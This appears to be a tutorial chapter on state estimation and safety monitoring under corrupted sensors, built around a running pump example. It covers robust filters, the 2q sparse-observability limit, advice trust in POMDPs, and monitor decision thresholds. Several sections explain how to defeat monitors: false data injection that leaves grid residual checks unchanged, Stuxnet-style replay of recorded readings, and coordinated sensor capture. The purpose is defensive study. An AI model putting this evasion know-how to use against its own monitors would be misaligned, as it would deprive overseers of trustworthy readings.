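A gate can also reject correct readings. Suppose a blade breaks and the vibration really jumps to 12. The innovation is 8, so the gate rejects this and every later reading of 12 until the variance of the prediction has grown enough to make them plausible. The variance grows by 0.05 per step, so this takes more than 120 steps.

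Another method changes the penalty for a gap between the estimate and a measurement. The Kalman estimate minimizes a sum of squares, so a measurement's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to the gap. A Huber loss is quadratic for small gaps and linear beyond a threshold, so the pull stops growing there. With a threshold of two standard deviations of the measurement noise, the reading of 52 moves the estimate by about 0.6, and so would a reading of 5,200. If the readings stay at 12 after a real jump, the estimate climbs by at least half a unit per step until it is close to 12. However, a run of false readings can move the estimate away from the true value just as fast.

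Duran-Martin and colleagues instead reduce a measurement's weight smoothly as its innovation grows. They multiply the assumed noise variance by 1 + r²/c², where r is the size of the innovation and c is a tuning constant, and then apply the usual Kalman formulas. With c = 3, the reading of 52 moves the vibration estimate by only 0.06, while a reading of 12 moves it by 0.32. A false reading can therefore move the estimate only by a limited amount, and the most extreme readings barely move it.

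They tested the method on a simulated object moving in two dimensions, in 500 runs of 1,000 steps. In one version the measurement noise had heavy tails, so large errors were fairly common. In the other, each measurement had a 5% chance of being centered on twice the true position. The smooth weighting tracked the object well in both versions and took about as long as the Kalman filter. One older robust filter worked only in the version with doubled positions, another worked in neither, and they took up to 5.3 times as long. A gated version of the new method also did well, though it made some large errors when positions were doubled. All of these filters represent belief as a distribution with a single peak, so they cannot represent "the sensor glitched" and "the blade broke" as two separate explanations.

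### Random times, adversarial values

A bound on the effect of one bad reading is of little use for a long record in which an adversary coordinates many bad readings. In 1994 Schick and Mitter proved guarantees for filtering with outliers, but they assumed that the designer knows the outliers' distribution, and the guarantees hold only as the contamination rate approaches zero. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) removed both restrictions in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*.

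In this model, the system is linear with Gaussian noise, and the agent knows its equations. At each step, the adversary gains control of the measurement with probability η, independently of the other steps, and η must be below one half. The adversary may know everything and can set the measurements it controls to any values, in a coordinated way, but it cannot choose which steps it controls. The agent does not know which measurements are false.

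No method can recover the true path exactly, even from clean data, because the system keeps changing at random and there is only one noisy measurement per step. So Chen and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an oracle, an imaginary estimator that knows which measurements are clean and uses only those. The score of an estimated path x̂ is

L(x̂) = (1/T) [ Σ over clean steps ‖B x̂ᵢ − yᵢ‖²/τ² + Σ over all steps ‖ŵᵢ‖²/σ² + a term for the starting state ]

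T is the number of steps, yᵢ is the measurement, B converts a state into the measurement it should produce, and τ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The first sum is small if the path fits the clean measurements. In the second, ŵᵢ is the random disturbance that the path requires at step i and σ² is the variance of such disturbances, so the sum is small if the path moves as the system normally does. The oracle's path has the lowest possible score, OPT. Chen and colleagues' algorithm finds a path that, with high probability, satisfies

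L(x̂) − OPT ≤ C η log(1/η) (m + d (σ²/τ²) log log T) + o(1)

Here d is the number of state variables, m is the number of values in each measurement, C depends on the system, and o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as T grows. The average extra error per step falls almost to zero as corruption becomes rare, and it hardly grows with the length of the record. With natural logarithms, log log T is 2.6 for a million steps and 3.3 for a trillion. The theorem requires that disturbances do not grow without limit and that enough clean measurements would determine the state.

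The algorithm uses a variable at each step to mark the measurement as clean or false. It searches for a path that obeys the system's equations and fits the measurements marked clean. It may mark at most about a share η of the measurements as false, and within any stretch of the record, those measurements may not contain much more than their share of the information about the state. The second restriction is reasonable because the corruption times are random. A direct search would take exponential time, so Chen and colleagues solve a relaxed version in polynomial time. A live version uses this procedure to remove outliers and runs an ordinary Kalman filter on the remaining measurements, with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

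Deleting every measurement above a fixed size does not work nearly as well. A random walk typically wanders a distance of about √T over T steps, so the cutoff must be at least that large to keep the genuine data. An adversary can then insert errors just below the cutoff, and the average extra error grows in proportion to T. A fixed cutoff does give reasonable results in systems that always return toward a resting point.

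The random timing is essential. Chen and colleagues prove this with a random walk of T steps in which the adversary may choose which share η of the measurements to corrupt. The adversary corrupts only measurements from the last 2ηT steps. It simulates a second random walk that starts from the true position at the beginning of this stretch, and on a random half of the steps it reports measurements of the fake walk. Half of the measurements in the stretch then fit each path, and nothing in the record shows which path is real, so any estimate must be far from at least one of them. With 100,000 steps and 5% corruption, the two paths typically end about 140 units apart, while the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. The same attack works with random timing once η reaches one half, which is why the theorem covers only smaller values of η.

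The theorem also does not cover a stuck sensor, because the sensor's false readings come one after another. The guarantee suits faults like radio interference that occurs at random moments. For persistent faults, an agent needs a model of the fault, as in the stuck-sensor calculation.

Chen and colleagues took the system's equations as known, but later work estimates them from corrupted data. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) do this from a single record in which s of the T observed states have arbitrary values. Like the earlier theorem, their result assumes that the corruption times do not depend on the data. For a system with n state variables and k nonzero coefficients, their error bound is of order √(k/T) + √(ns/T), apart from logarithmic factors. More data shrink the first term, but if a fixed share of the record is false, s grows with T and the second term stays the same.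 Their method uses observations of the whole state at each step, whereas *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers systems where part of the state is hidden and proves error bounds for attack probabilities below one half.

### What readings alone cannot settle

The fake random walk and the pump at ε = 4/9 are examples of a general limit. Suppose two hypotheses each specify what the pump is doing and how the sensor behaves, and the next reading has the same probability under both after any history and action. Then no record of readings, however long, can change the odds between them.

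The proof takes a few lines. Under a hypothesis h, the probability of a whole record is a product with two factors for each step:

Pr(action | history) × Pr(reading | history, action, h)

The first factor does not depend on h, because the agent chooses its actions from the history alone. The second is the same under both hypotheses by assumption, so the two products are equal and the likelihood ratio of the record is 1. By Bayes' rule, the record leaves the odds unchanged.

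This limit did not apply to the stuck sensor because it never gave a false "warning", which over a long run distinguished it from a working sensor on a sound pump. A sensor that gave a "warning" at random on one step in ten would be a better imitation. Suppose the pump's condition is fixed, with a 0.02 probability that it is failing and, independently, a 0.05 probability that the sensor imitates a sound pump in this way. A long record typical of a sound pump rules out a failing pump with a working sensor. The remaining possibilities are a sound pump, with probability 0.98, and a failing pump with an imitating sensor, with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The agent's belief in failure therefore settles at about 0.001 even if the pump is failing, and more data from the same sensor will never reveal the failure.

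That leaves three ways to tell the hypotheses apart. The first is prior knowledge, such as maintenance records that show how often these sensors fail. The second is another channel whose readings would differ between the hypotheses. Designers install several sensors for this reason, though an intruder may control some of them too. The third is an action whose expected result differs between the hypotheses, such as inspecting the pump, as long as the findings can be trusted.

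Inspecting the pump also gives evidence about the sensor. In the stuck-sensor example, the probability of a stuck sensor was 0.40 after twenty "normal" readings. If an inspection finds the pump failing, that probability rises to 0.99, because a working sensor would almost certainly have given warnings. If the inspection finds the pump sound, the probability falls to 0.30.

### Learning how far to trust advice

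A recommendation from a person or another program is also evidence about the state if the adviser can see things the agent cannot. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) adds such recommendations to the belief update of a POMDP. The agent calculates how likely the adviser would be to recommend each action in each state, and uses these probabilities as an observation model. In one version, the probability of recommending action σ in state s is proportional to exp(λQ(s, σ)), where Q(s, σ) is the expected total reward for taking that action and acting optimally afterward, and λ measures the adviser's reliability. If three actions have Q values of 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 1 recommends the best one 67% of the time. The advice is random at λ = 0 and almost always right at λ = 5.

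They tested this on Tag, a game in which the agent chases an opponent it can see only when both are in the same cell, and on RockSample, in which a robot looks for valuable rocks with a noisy sensor. With an all-knowing adviser, the agent scored nearly as well as if it could see the state. On one RockSample map, it scored 16.4 and received 2.8 suggestions that differed from its own plan, while an agent that obeyed every suggestion scored 16.9 and received 8.4 such suggestions. Updating the belief gets more out of each suggestion because it also changes the agent's later actions. Advice still helped when more than half of it was random. But the agent assumed a fixed λ, and they warn that a malicious adviser could distort its belief.

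*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) treats an adviser's reliability as part of the hidden state, like the condition of the pump's sensor. The agent keeps a joint belief over the state of the game and five possible values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10). Good advice raises the probability of the high values, and bad advice lowers it. The table gives average scores in Tag for three advisers.

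| Agent | Adviser with λ = 1 | Adviser with λ = 2 | Adviser with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Obeys every suggestion | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 | −5.7 | −3.9 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| Infers λ | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

The agent that infers λ does about as well as one that knows it from the start. Trusting the adviser too much can be worse than having no advice. On a RockSample map with eight rocks and an adviser at λ = 1, the agent that assumed λ = 5 scored 15.0, an agent without advice scored 21.6, and the agent that inferred λ scored 23.6.

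An adviser may also get tired, or its information may go out of date. To allow for this, Asmar and Kochenderfer gave the agent a model in which λ changes with probability 0.05 at each step. When they lowered the adviser's quality partway through a run of Tag games, this agent recovered faster than one that assumed a constant λ. However, it gives old evidence about the adviser less weight, so it never becomes very sure of the adviser.

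In another version, the agent receives advice only when it asks, and asking uses up a step in Tag. With a purely random adviser, an agent that assumed λ = 5 asked 21.6 times per game and scored −15.0. An agent that inferred a constant λ soon stopped asking, averaging 0.33 requests per game, and scored −11.3. This was slightly worse than the −10.8 of an agent that never asked, because it used steps to learn that the adviser was useless. The agent that allowed λ to change kept checking whether the adviser had improved. It asked 5.75 times per game and scored −12.6.

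The five values of λ range from random advice to nearly perfect advice, and none describes an adviser who recommends bad actions on purpose. If the agent meets such an adviser, it can at best conclude that the advice is random and ignore it. At worst, it comes to believe that the game is in a state where the bad advice would have been good.

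## How many false sensors an estimate can survive

The usual protection against a false sensor is to install more sensors. How much this helps depends on what each one measures and how many can be false at once.

Suppose two instruments, each exact unless corrupted, measure a constant pressure, and one reads 10 while the other reads 50. At least one is corrupted, but the readings don't show which. With three instruments reading 10, 10 and 50, an agent that knows at most one is corrupted can conclude that the pressure is 10. If two could be corrupted, the pressure might be 50, because an intruder could have set both of the matching readings.

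Redundant sensors work like error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so the receiver can repair damage. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can correct one wrong copy of each. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) works out this connection for sensors. If the sensors are identical and noise-free, and up to q of them may be false, it takes q + 1 sensors to detect that any are false and 2q + 1 to recover the true value.

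### The 2q condition

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended this count to systems whose state changes and whose sensors measure different things. In their basic model there is no noise:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + eₜ

Each of the p sensors has one row in C. The attack vector e has zero entries for honest sensors and can have any values for captured ones. The agent knows A and C. It also knows that an intruder controls the same sensors throughout, at most q of them, but not which ones.

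Consider two possible initial states that differ by z. Without an attack, their readings at step t would differ by CAᵗz. The difference shows up in a sensor if that sensor's entry in CAᵗz is nonzero at some step. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the agent can always recover the initial state from T steps of readings exactly when every nonzero z shows up in more than 2q sensors:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ supp(CA²z) ∪ …| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

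Here supp is the set of sensors with nonzero entries, and the union runs over the T steps.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose some z shows up in only 2q sensors or fewer. Divide those sensors into two groups, A and B, of at most q each, and compare two situations:

- The initial state is z. The intruder controls group B and makes it report what it would report if the initial state were 0.
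- The initial state is 0. The intruder controls group A and makes it report what it would report if the initial state were z.

In both situations, group A's readings fit z, group B's fit 0, and the other sensors read the same for either state. The two records are identical, so no method can identify the true state.

The condition is also sufficient. If two different states could each explain the same record with at most q captured sensors, their difference could show up only in sensors that are captured under one explanation or the other. There are at most 2q of these, which contradicts the condition.

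A difference can show up in at most p sensors, so q must be less than p/2. An estimate from five sensors can tolerate at most two false ones, and an estimate from four can tolerate only one. Fawzi and colleagues also show that almost every choice of A and C reaches this maximum within n steps, where n is the number of state variables, and that waiting longer never helps.

However, "almost every" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and in real equipment many entries are exactly zero. Suppose the pump's state consists of its vibration level and the amount by which that level grows at each step. Two sensors measure the level and a third measures the growth. A difference in level alone affects only the two level sensors, so the agent cannot correct even one false sensor. If the level sensors disagree by a constant amount, the growth readings are consistent with either of them. If an engineer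 replaces the growth sensor with a third level sensor, the agent can correct one false sensor. It then needs two steps of readings, because a difference in growth alone takes a step to affect the level.

Equivalently, the uncorrupted readings must still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. Engineers call such a system 2q-sparse observable. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparsity in control problems* that without some limit on the number of captured sensors, extra sensors and longer records do not help the agent, because each new reading may contain a new unknown attack value.

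### Trusted sensors and smaller questions

An agent often doesn't need to recover the whole state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a monitor in a mobile phone network that takes control away from a learned program when the network nears an unsafe condition. The monitor only has to determine whether the network is safe, so the 2q condition has to hold only for differences that affect safety. In a noise-free model of one network, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if it had to recover the full state, two if it checked for outages in individual cells, and three if it checked only the total load.

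Trusted sensors can help even more. Phones report some of the network's measurements, and an intruder can use phones to feed in false data. Base stations compute other measurements internally. If the trusted measurements alone are enough to determine the state, it can still be estimated when all the others are false. In Al-Eryani's example, three trusted counters were enough, and they raised the limit from two false channels to six.

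Al-Eryani also found that the calculated limit can be very sensitive to errors in the model. When engineers estimate A and C from data, an entry that should be zero may come out slightly nonzero. The pump's growth sensor might then appear to respond very slightly to the vibration level, and the formal test would count three sensors where only two are useful. In the network example, model errors of a fraction of a percent changed the calculated limit by a factor of three. A stated limit therefore means little without a minimum strength at which a difference counts as visible.

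### What noise changes

Noisy sensors disagree even when none is corrupted, so the agent cannot just look for two readings that match. Mishra and colleagues consider three noisy sensors that measure a slowly wandering quantity, where an attacker controls at most one sensor. Their method runs a Kalman filter on the readings from each pair of sensors and checks over a long period whether the errors are as small as the noise model predicts. It then uses a pair that passes.

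A captured sensor can pass this check if its false readings do little harm, so the guarantee covers the error in the estimate but not the identification of every captured sensor. The intruder can always make the captured sensors useless, for example by setting them to zero. No method can then do better than a Kalman filter that uses only the sensors that were not captured. Mishra and colleagues prove that their method achieves this bound for the worst choice of captured sensors, provided the 2q condition holds and the period is long enough.

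Protecting against one captured instrument can increase the variance only modestly. With three uncorrupted copies of the pump's vibration instrument, the variance of the Kalman filter's predictions settles at 0.140. With two, it settles at 0.164, so the protection raises the guaranteed variance by about 17%.

### What the decoder costs to compute

Fawzi and colleagues' best decoder looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the measurements. It corrects as many false sensors as any method can, but the search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. If ten of 30 sensors are false, there are about 30 million possible sets of ten.

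A faster method minimizes the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have them. For the three pressure instruments, this gives the median, 10. But it can fail when the best decoder would succeed. Suppose the third instrument uses a unit one tenth as large, so that its false value of 50 appears as 500. Its discrepancies now count ten times as much as the others', so the method returns 50. Converting the units fixes this example, but in a larger system there may be no simple rescaling that works. The faster method is certain to correct q false sensors only if, for every possible difference in state, the total effect on any q sensors is smaller than the total effect on the rest.

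*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) identifies systems for which an exact solution can also be computed quickly. A linear system's behavior combines basic patterns of growth, decay or oscillation, one for each eigenvalue of A. If at least 2q + 1 sensors can observe each pattern, the agent can recover the state in polynomial time. When each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector, this requirement is the same as the 2q condition. For other systems, even checking the 2q condition is computationally hard.

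### Later extensions and a disputed limit

An attacker who captures actuators, the devices that carry out the agent's commands, makes the problem harder by changing the state itself. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019), Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues proved a matching condition for up to r false actuators and s false sensors. The readings must still determine the state when any 2r actuators have unknown inputs and any 2s sensors are missing. False sensors must still number fewer than half, but in some systems every actuator can be false.

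*Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) deals with a system that processes encrypted readings, so the computer estimating the state cannot see their values. The proposed encryption reveals only a signal that indicates an attack.

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, disputes the limit of one half. The method removes each possible set of captured sensors in turn and calculates the state from the rest. Under a weaker condition than 2q-sparse observability, the resulting list must contain the true state. Liu acknowledges that this is not enough to identify the true state, so the method selects a value that appears more than once. If the true pressure is 10 and three of five instruments are false, the method gives the right answer for readings of 10, 10, 50, 73 and 22. But an intruder can defeat it by setting all three false instruments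 to 50. Liu argues that such failures are hard to bring about, but the 2q condition still holds for intruders who know the system and coordinate their readings.

According to Ballotta and colleagues, the theory for analyzing a stored record of a linear system is now well established. Live estimators that use only the current reading are still an open area, and so are nonlinear systems. No one has fully analyzed how live estimators behave with noise, even for attacks that stay constant over time.

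### False data that fit the model

Power grid operators estimate the state of the grid from many meter readings. In a common linear model, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, e is measurement error and H is the measurement matrix. The estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. To find bad data, their software calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if it is too large.

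Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that some false readings leave the residual exactly as it was. The intruder chooses any error c and adds Hc to the readings:

New estimate: (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

New residual: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is now wrong by c, but the alarm is no more likely to sound than before. The readings of uncorrupted meters would also change by Hc if the state really changed by c, so the false readings are consistent with each other. Adding 5 to the readings of all three pressure instruments has the same effect.

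The intruder needs to control only the meters whose entries in Hc are nonzero. In a standard test model of a grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, shifting one state variable by a chosen amount usually took only 10 meters. The 2q condition therefore means that an estimator using a single set of readings from this grid cannot be sure of correcting more than four false meters. That is far fewer than half of the meters, which would be 561, so the number of sensors alone is a poor guide to a system's resistance to attack.

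In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe the practical obstacles. The intruder must know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and that information is normally available only in control centers. Many meters are in protected places. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

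### Replayed readings and secret signals

Replaying old data takes much less knowledge. The best-known case is the Stuxnet worm, which attacked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack. It then drove the centrifuges at destructive speeds while replaying the recording in a loop to the alarm software and the control room.

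If a plant is running steadily, an intruder can replay the last hour's readings and pass the usual checks, because the old readings have the same statistical properties as the present ones. An abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, a University of California series, compares the method to burglars playing back recorded security video. The intruder needs to know that the plant should be in a steady state, but doesn't need to understand its dynamics.

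An intruder who replays every sensor leaves no genuine readings to compare with the false ones, so the agent has to act in order to detect the attack. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small, secret random signal, now called a watermark, to the control input. A replay can then be detected because the earlier recording lacks the signal's effects, which genuine readings would show. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) and *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) developed the method further.

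Suppose the agent slightly raises or lowers the pump's speed at random on each step, which moves the vibration up or down by 0.2 millimeters per second. It forecasts each reading ignoring the latest speed change, then subtracts the forecast from the actual reading to get the error. It reverses the sign of the error whenever it lowered the speed, and averages the results. The average tends toward 0.2 for genuine readings and toward 0 for replayed ones.

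Forecast errors for the vibration instrument have a standard deviation of about 1. After 25 steps, their average has a standard error of 0.2, which is too large to separate the two cases. After 900 steps, the standard error is 0.033 and the cases are six standard errors apart. A speed change half as large would need four times as many steps. Larger changes speed up detection but make control less accurate or use more energy.

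*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that the original watermarking scheme catches intruders who only eavesdrop but misses those who also work out a model of the system. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar propose a version for a simple system with one input and one output. In this version, a malicious sensor cannot significantly distort its readings without detection, provided the actuator keeps its random signal secret from the sensor. Al-Eryani adds that a monitor needs its own control input to use a watermark, so a monitor that only reads data cannot use one. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the defender keeps changing the system's dynamics.

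### Sensors and monitors that fail together

The 2q condition protects an estimate only if no more than q sensors are false at once. Ballotta and colleagues justify such a limit by the intruder's limited resources and the distance between sensors. But if five sensors run the same software, an intruder who finds a flaw in it may capture all five. Failure of a shared power supply, a common calibration error or icy weather can also make several sensors false at once, without any intruder.

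The same problem affects monitors that watch for failures. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of pump failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same failure with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, which makes them together 100 times better than one. Now suppose that with probability s a shared cause makes all three miss a failure, and that otherwise they miss it independently. If each monitor still misses 10% overall, the probability that all three miss is

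s + (1 − s) × ((0.1 − s)/(1 − s))³

| Share of each monitor's misses due to the shared cause | Failures that all three miss, out of 10,000 | Improvement over one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 times |
| 1% | 20 | 51 times |
| 10% | 107 | 9 times |
| 50% | 501 | 2 times |
| All | 1,000 | None |

If one miss in ten has a cause that all the monitors share, using several monitors loses most of its benefit. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because even a hundred would all miss the same 100 failures per 10,000 due to the shared cause. Adding a different kind of monitor, which the shared cause does not affect, would help more.

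Testing each monitor separately doesn't reveal the problem, because every row of the table has the same individual miss rate of 10%. An engineer has to take the failures that one monitor missed and find what share of them the other two also missed. That share would be 1% if the monitors were independent, and almost 11% if a tenth of the misses had a shared cause.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a flight-control function called MCAS used only one of them at a time. When that sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left sensor had a calibration error of about 21 degrees from an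 earlier repair. On that flight, MCAS relied on the left sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The same false value triggered a stall warning on the captain's side and distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. The crew faced several problems that seemed separate but had one cause. Less than five months later, a 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed after MCAS again acted on false readings from one sensor, killing 157 people.

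Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors. If their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more while the wing flaps are retracted, MCAS does not act. As with the two pressure instruments, the comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong, but it is still useful because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

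## Deciding from a belief when to continue, inspect or stop

A safety monitor must choose whether to let a system run, inspect it or stop it. This choice can be modelled as a POMDP in which the hidden state is whether the system is still safe, and there are penalties for leaving a failure unnoticed, inspecting and stopping. The pump example has this form, with an overhaul as the stopping action. Since the monitor can choose actions using its belief in place of the hidden state, it only has to find the values of b, its belief that the system has failed, at which the best action changes.

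At each step a reading arrives, the agent updates b, and then it acts. An inspection is immediate, and if it finds the pump failing, the agent overhauls the pump at once. An overhauled pump is sound for the rest of the step. The expected costs of the coming step are:

- Continue: 50b
- Inspect: 3 + 20b
- Overhaul: 20

Continuing and inspecting cost the same when 50b = 3 + 20b, which gives b = 0.10. Inspecting and overhauling cost the same when 3 + 20b = 20, which gives b = 0.85. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore continues when b is below 0.10, inspects when b is between 0.10 and 0.85, and overhauls without inspecting when b is above 0.85.

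With these boundaries, the ordinary filter's error changes the decision. After twenty "normal" readings, the agent that allowed for a stuck sensor had a belief of 0.14. Its expected cost is 7.0 if it continues and 5.8 if it inspects, so it inspects. Under the ordinary filter's belief of 0.003, the expected cost of continuing is about 0.13, so an agent that relies on that filter lets the pump run. The agent that allows for a stuck sensor reaches the 0.10 boundary at the eighteenth consecutive "normal" reading.

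Sometimes a large uncertainty about the sensor doesn't affect the decision. With a contamination rate of 0.1, one "warning" left the agent's belief between 0.15 and 0.29, and a second moved it to between 0.46 and 0.82. Inspecting is the right choice at every value in both intervals. After the third "warning", the interval is 0.79 to 0.98, and the choice now depends on what the glitches are like.

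### Looking further ahead

A failing pump that the agent leaves alone will still be failing at the next step, and the one-step rule ignores that cost. The Bellman equation includes it. For the pump, written in costs and without discounting, it is

Cₙ(b) = min { 50b + E[Cₙ₋₁(b′)], 3 + 20b + Fₙ₋₁, 20 + Fₙ₋₁ }

Cₙ(b) is the lowest expected cost over n steps, and b′ is the belief after the next reading. Fₙ₋₁ is the expected cost of the remaining n − 1 steps if the pump is sound during the current step, as it is after an overhaul or an inspection.

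Suppose two steps remain and b = 0.08. If the agent continues, the predicted belief at the next step is 0.098. A "warning" then has probability 0.179 and raises the belief to 0.50, at which the best action is to inspect, with an expected cost of 12.9. A "normal" has probability 0.821 and lowers the belief to 0.012, at which the best action is to continue, with an expected cost of 0.6. Weighted by these probabilities, the average expected cost is 2.8. The same calculation for a pump that is sound during the first step gives 0.8.

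| Action at b = 0.08 | Cost of this step | Expected cost of the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4.0 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Inspect | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Overhaul | 20.0 | 0.8 | 20.8 |

The agent would have continued if it looked only one step ahead, but it inspects when it looks two steps ahead. The lower boundary falls from 0.10 to 0.055, and settles at 0.052 with more steps. The upper boundary stays at 0.85 because inspection and overhaul both leave the pump in sound condition, so their future costs are the same.

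With a working sensor, the best policy is to inspect at every "warning" and otherwise let the pump run, because after an inspection or overhaul a "warning" always takes the belief above 0.15 and a "normal" keeps it below 0.003. The long-run cost is 0.86 per step, and about 83% of the inspections find a sound pump. If the agent must also allow for a stuck sensor, its belief covers four combinations of pump and sensor condition instead of just two pump conditions, and the look-ahead boundary is no longer a single number.

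### Why the value function is convex

Smallwood and Sondik proved in 1973 that the value function V(b) in the Bellman equation is piecewise linear and convex for any finite number of steps, so its graph consists of straight pieces and bends only upward.

A fixed plan states what to do now and what to do after each possible reading. One two-step plan for the pump is to continue now, then inspect after a "warning" and continue after a "normal". It costs 0.8 on average if the pump is sound now and 75.7 if it is failing. If the agent believes the pump is failing with probability b, the plan's expected cost is 0.8(1 − b) + 75.7b, which is a straight line in b. Every fixed plan has such a line. When the lines show expected reward, the agent picks the plan with the highest line at each belief, so the value function is the maximum of several straight lines and is always convex. With costs, as in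 the pump example, the agent picks the lowest line instead, so the function is concave.

The difficulty is that the number of plans grows rapidly with their length. With three actions and two readings, there are 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most are not the best choice at any belief. For the pump, only three of the 27 two-step plans are best at some belief, one for each first action, and three lines are still enough for any longer horizon. Exact solvers save work by discarding the useless lines, but in larger problems the number that remain can still grow very quickly.

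### What information is worth

If the agent could not inspect the pump, its best one-step cost would be the smaller of 50b and 20. If it knew the pump's condition, it would overhaul only a failing pump and pay 20b on average. The value of knowing is the difference:

min(50b, 20) − 20b

This is zero when the agent is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 12 at b = 0.4, where continuing and overhauling without inspecting cost the same. It exceeds the inspection cost of 3 exactly when b is between 0.10 and 0.85, which gives another way to derive the two boundaries.

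*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) defines the value of information for a stream of readings as the value of the best policy that responds to observations minus the value of the best policy that ignores them. It shows that this difference is never negative. The possible beliefs after a reading, weighted by their probabilities, average to the belief before it. Because value is a convex function of belief, the average value of those later beliefs is at least the value of the earlier one, so an agent that reads the sensor before acting can expect to do at least as well as one that does not.

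The pump's sensor reduces the cost per step from 2.39 to 0.86. The higher figure is the cost of inspecting every third step, which is the best fixed schedule for an agent without the sensor.

The guarantee holds only if the observation model is right. If the sensor sticks at "normal", an agent that trusts the ordinary filter does far worse than it would with no sensor, because it never inspects the pump. The pump eventually fails, and the agent incurs a penalty of 50 on every step from then on.

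A large change in belief is not always valuable. Laouar and colleagues point out that readings can lead to very different beliefs that still call for the same action. For example, one reading might move the belief in pump failure to 0.3 and another might move it to 0.7. The agent would inspect in either case, so the reading has no value for that decision. Laouar and colleagues also note that a measure of uncertainty alone does not capture the value of information, though some planners favor actions that reduce uncertainty.

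### QMDP and the missing motive to inspect

Solving for every belief is expensive, so a popular shortcut called QMDP, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 1995, first solves the problem as if the state were visible. This gives Q(s, a), the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full knowledge of the state. The agent then chooses the action that maximizes

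Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this method effectively assumes partial observability disappears after a single step. Its values are therefore too optimistic. Hauskrecht notes that because the method needs only one linear function per action, it takes no more computation than solving the fully observed problem.

The shortcut fails when gathering information has a cost and the information is useful only at a later decision. Suppose the pump's sensor has lost power, and an inspection now takes a full step. The pump keeps running, and the finding arrives just before the next decision. Whether the pump is sound or failing, inspecting costs 3 more than continuing and leads to the same next condition as continuing would. QMDP assumes that the agent will know the condition by then anyway, so it assigns the finding no value, and the agent never inspects,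 whatever its belief.

With little or no discounting, QMDP has the agent run the pump until its belief in failure passes 0.287, then overhaul it without inspecting it first. The agent overhauls the pump every 17 steps, and the average cost is 8.4 per step. Ordering a slower inspection every third step lowers the average cost to 2.39, the same as with immediate inspections. If an inspection and any repair fit into one step, as in the earlier calculations, QMDP does include the benefit of inspecting.

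*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) identifies a class of information-gathering actions that QMDP and a related shortcut never take. An agent using QMDP can still become less uncertain, but only incidentally, according to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025). QMDP therefore suits problems where good readings keep arriving whatever the agent does.

### Solvers for larger problems

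Point-based solvers use straight lines, as the exact method does, but compute them only at selected beliefs, usually ones the agent is likely to reach. For each action at a selected belief, the solver finds the best current line after each possible reading and combines these lines into a new one. It keeps the best new line for each belief and repeats the process. Each line gives the value of a real plan, so the highest line never overstates what the agent can achieve, although it may understate it at beliefs far from the selected ones. For the pump, three well-chosen beliefs, such as 0.0025, 0.2 and 0.95, are enough to find all the lines of the exact solution.

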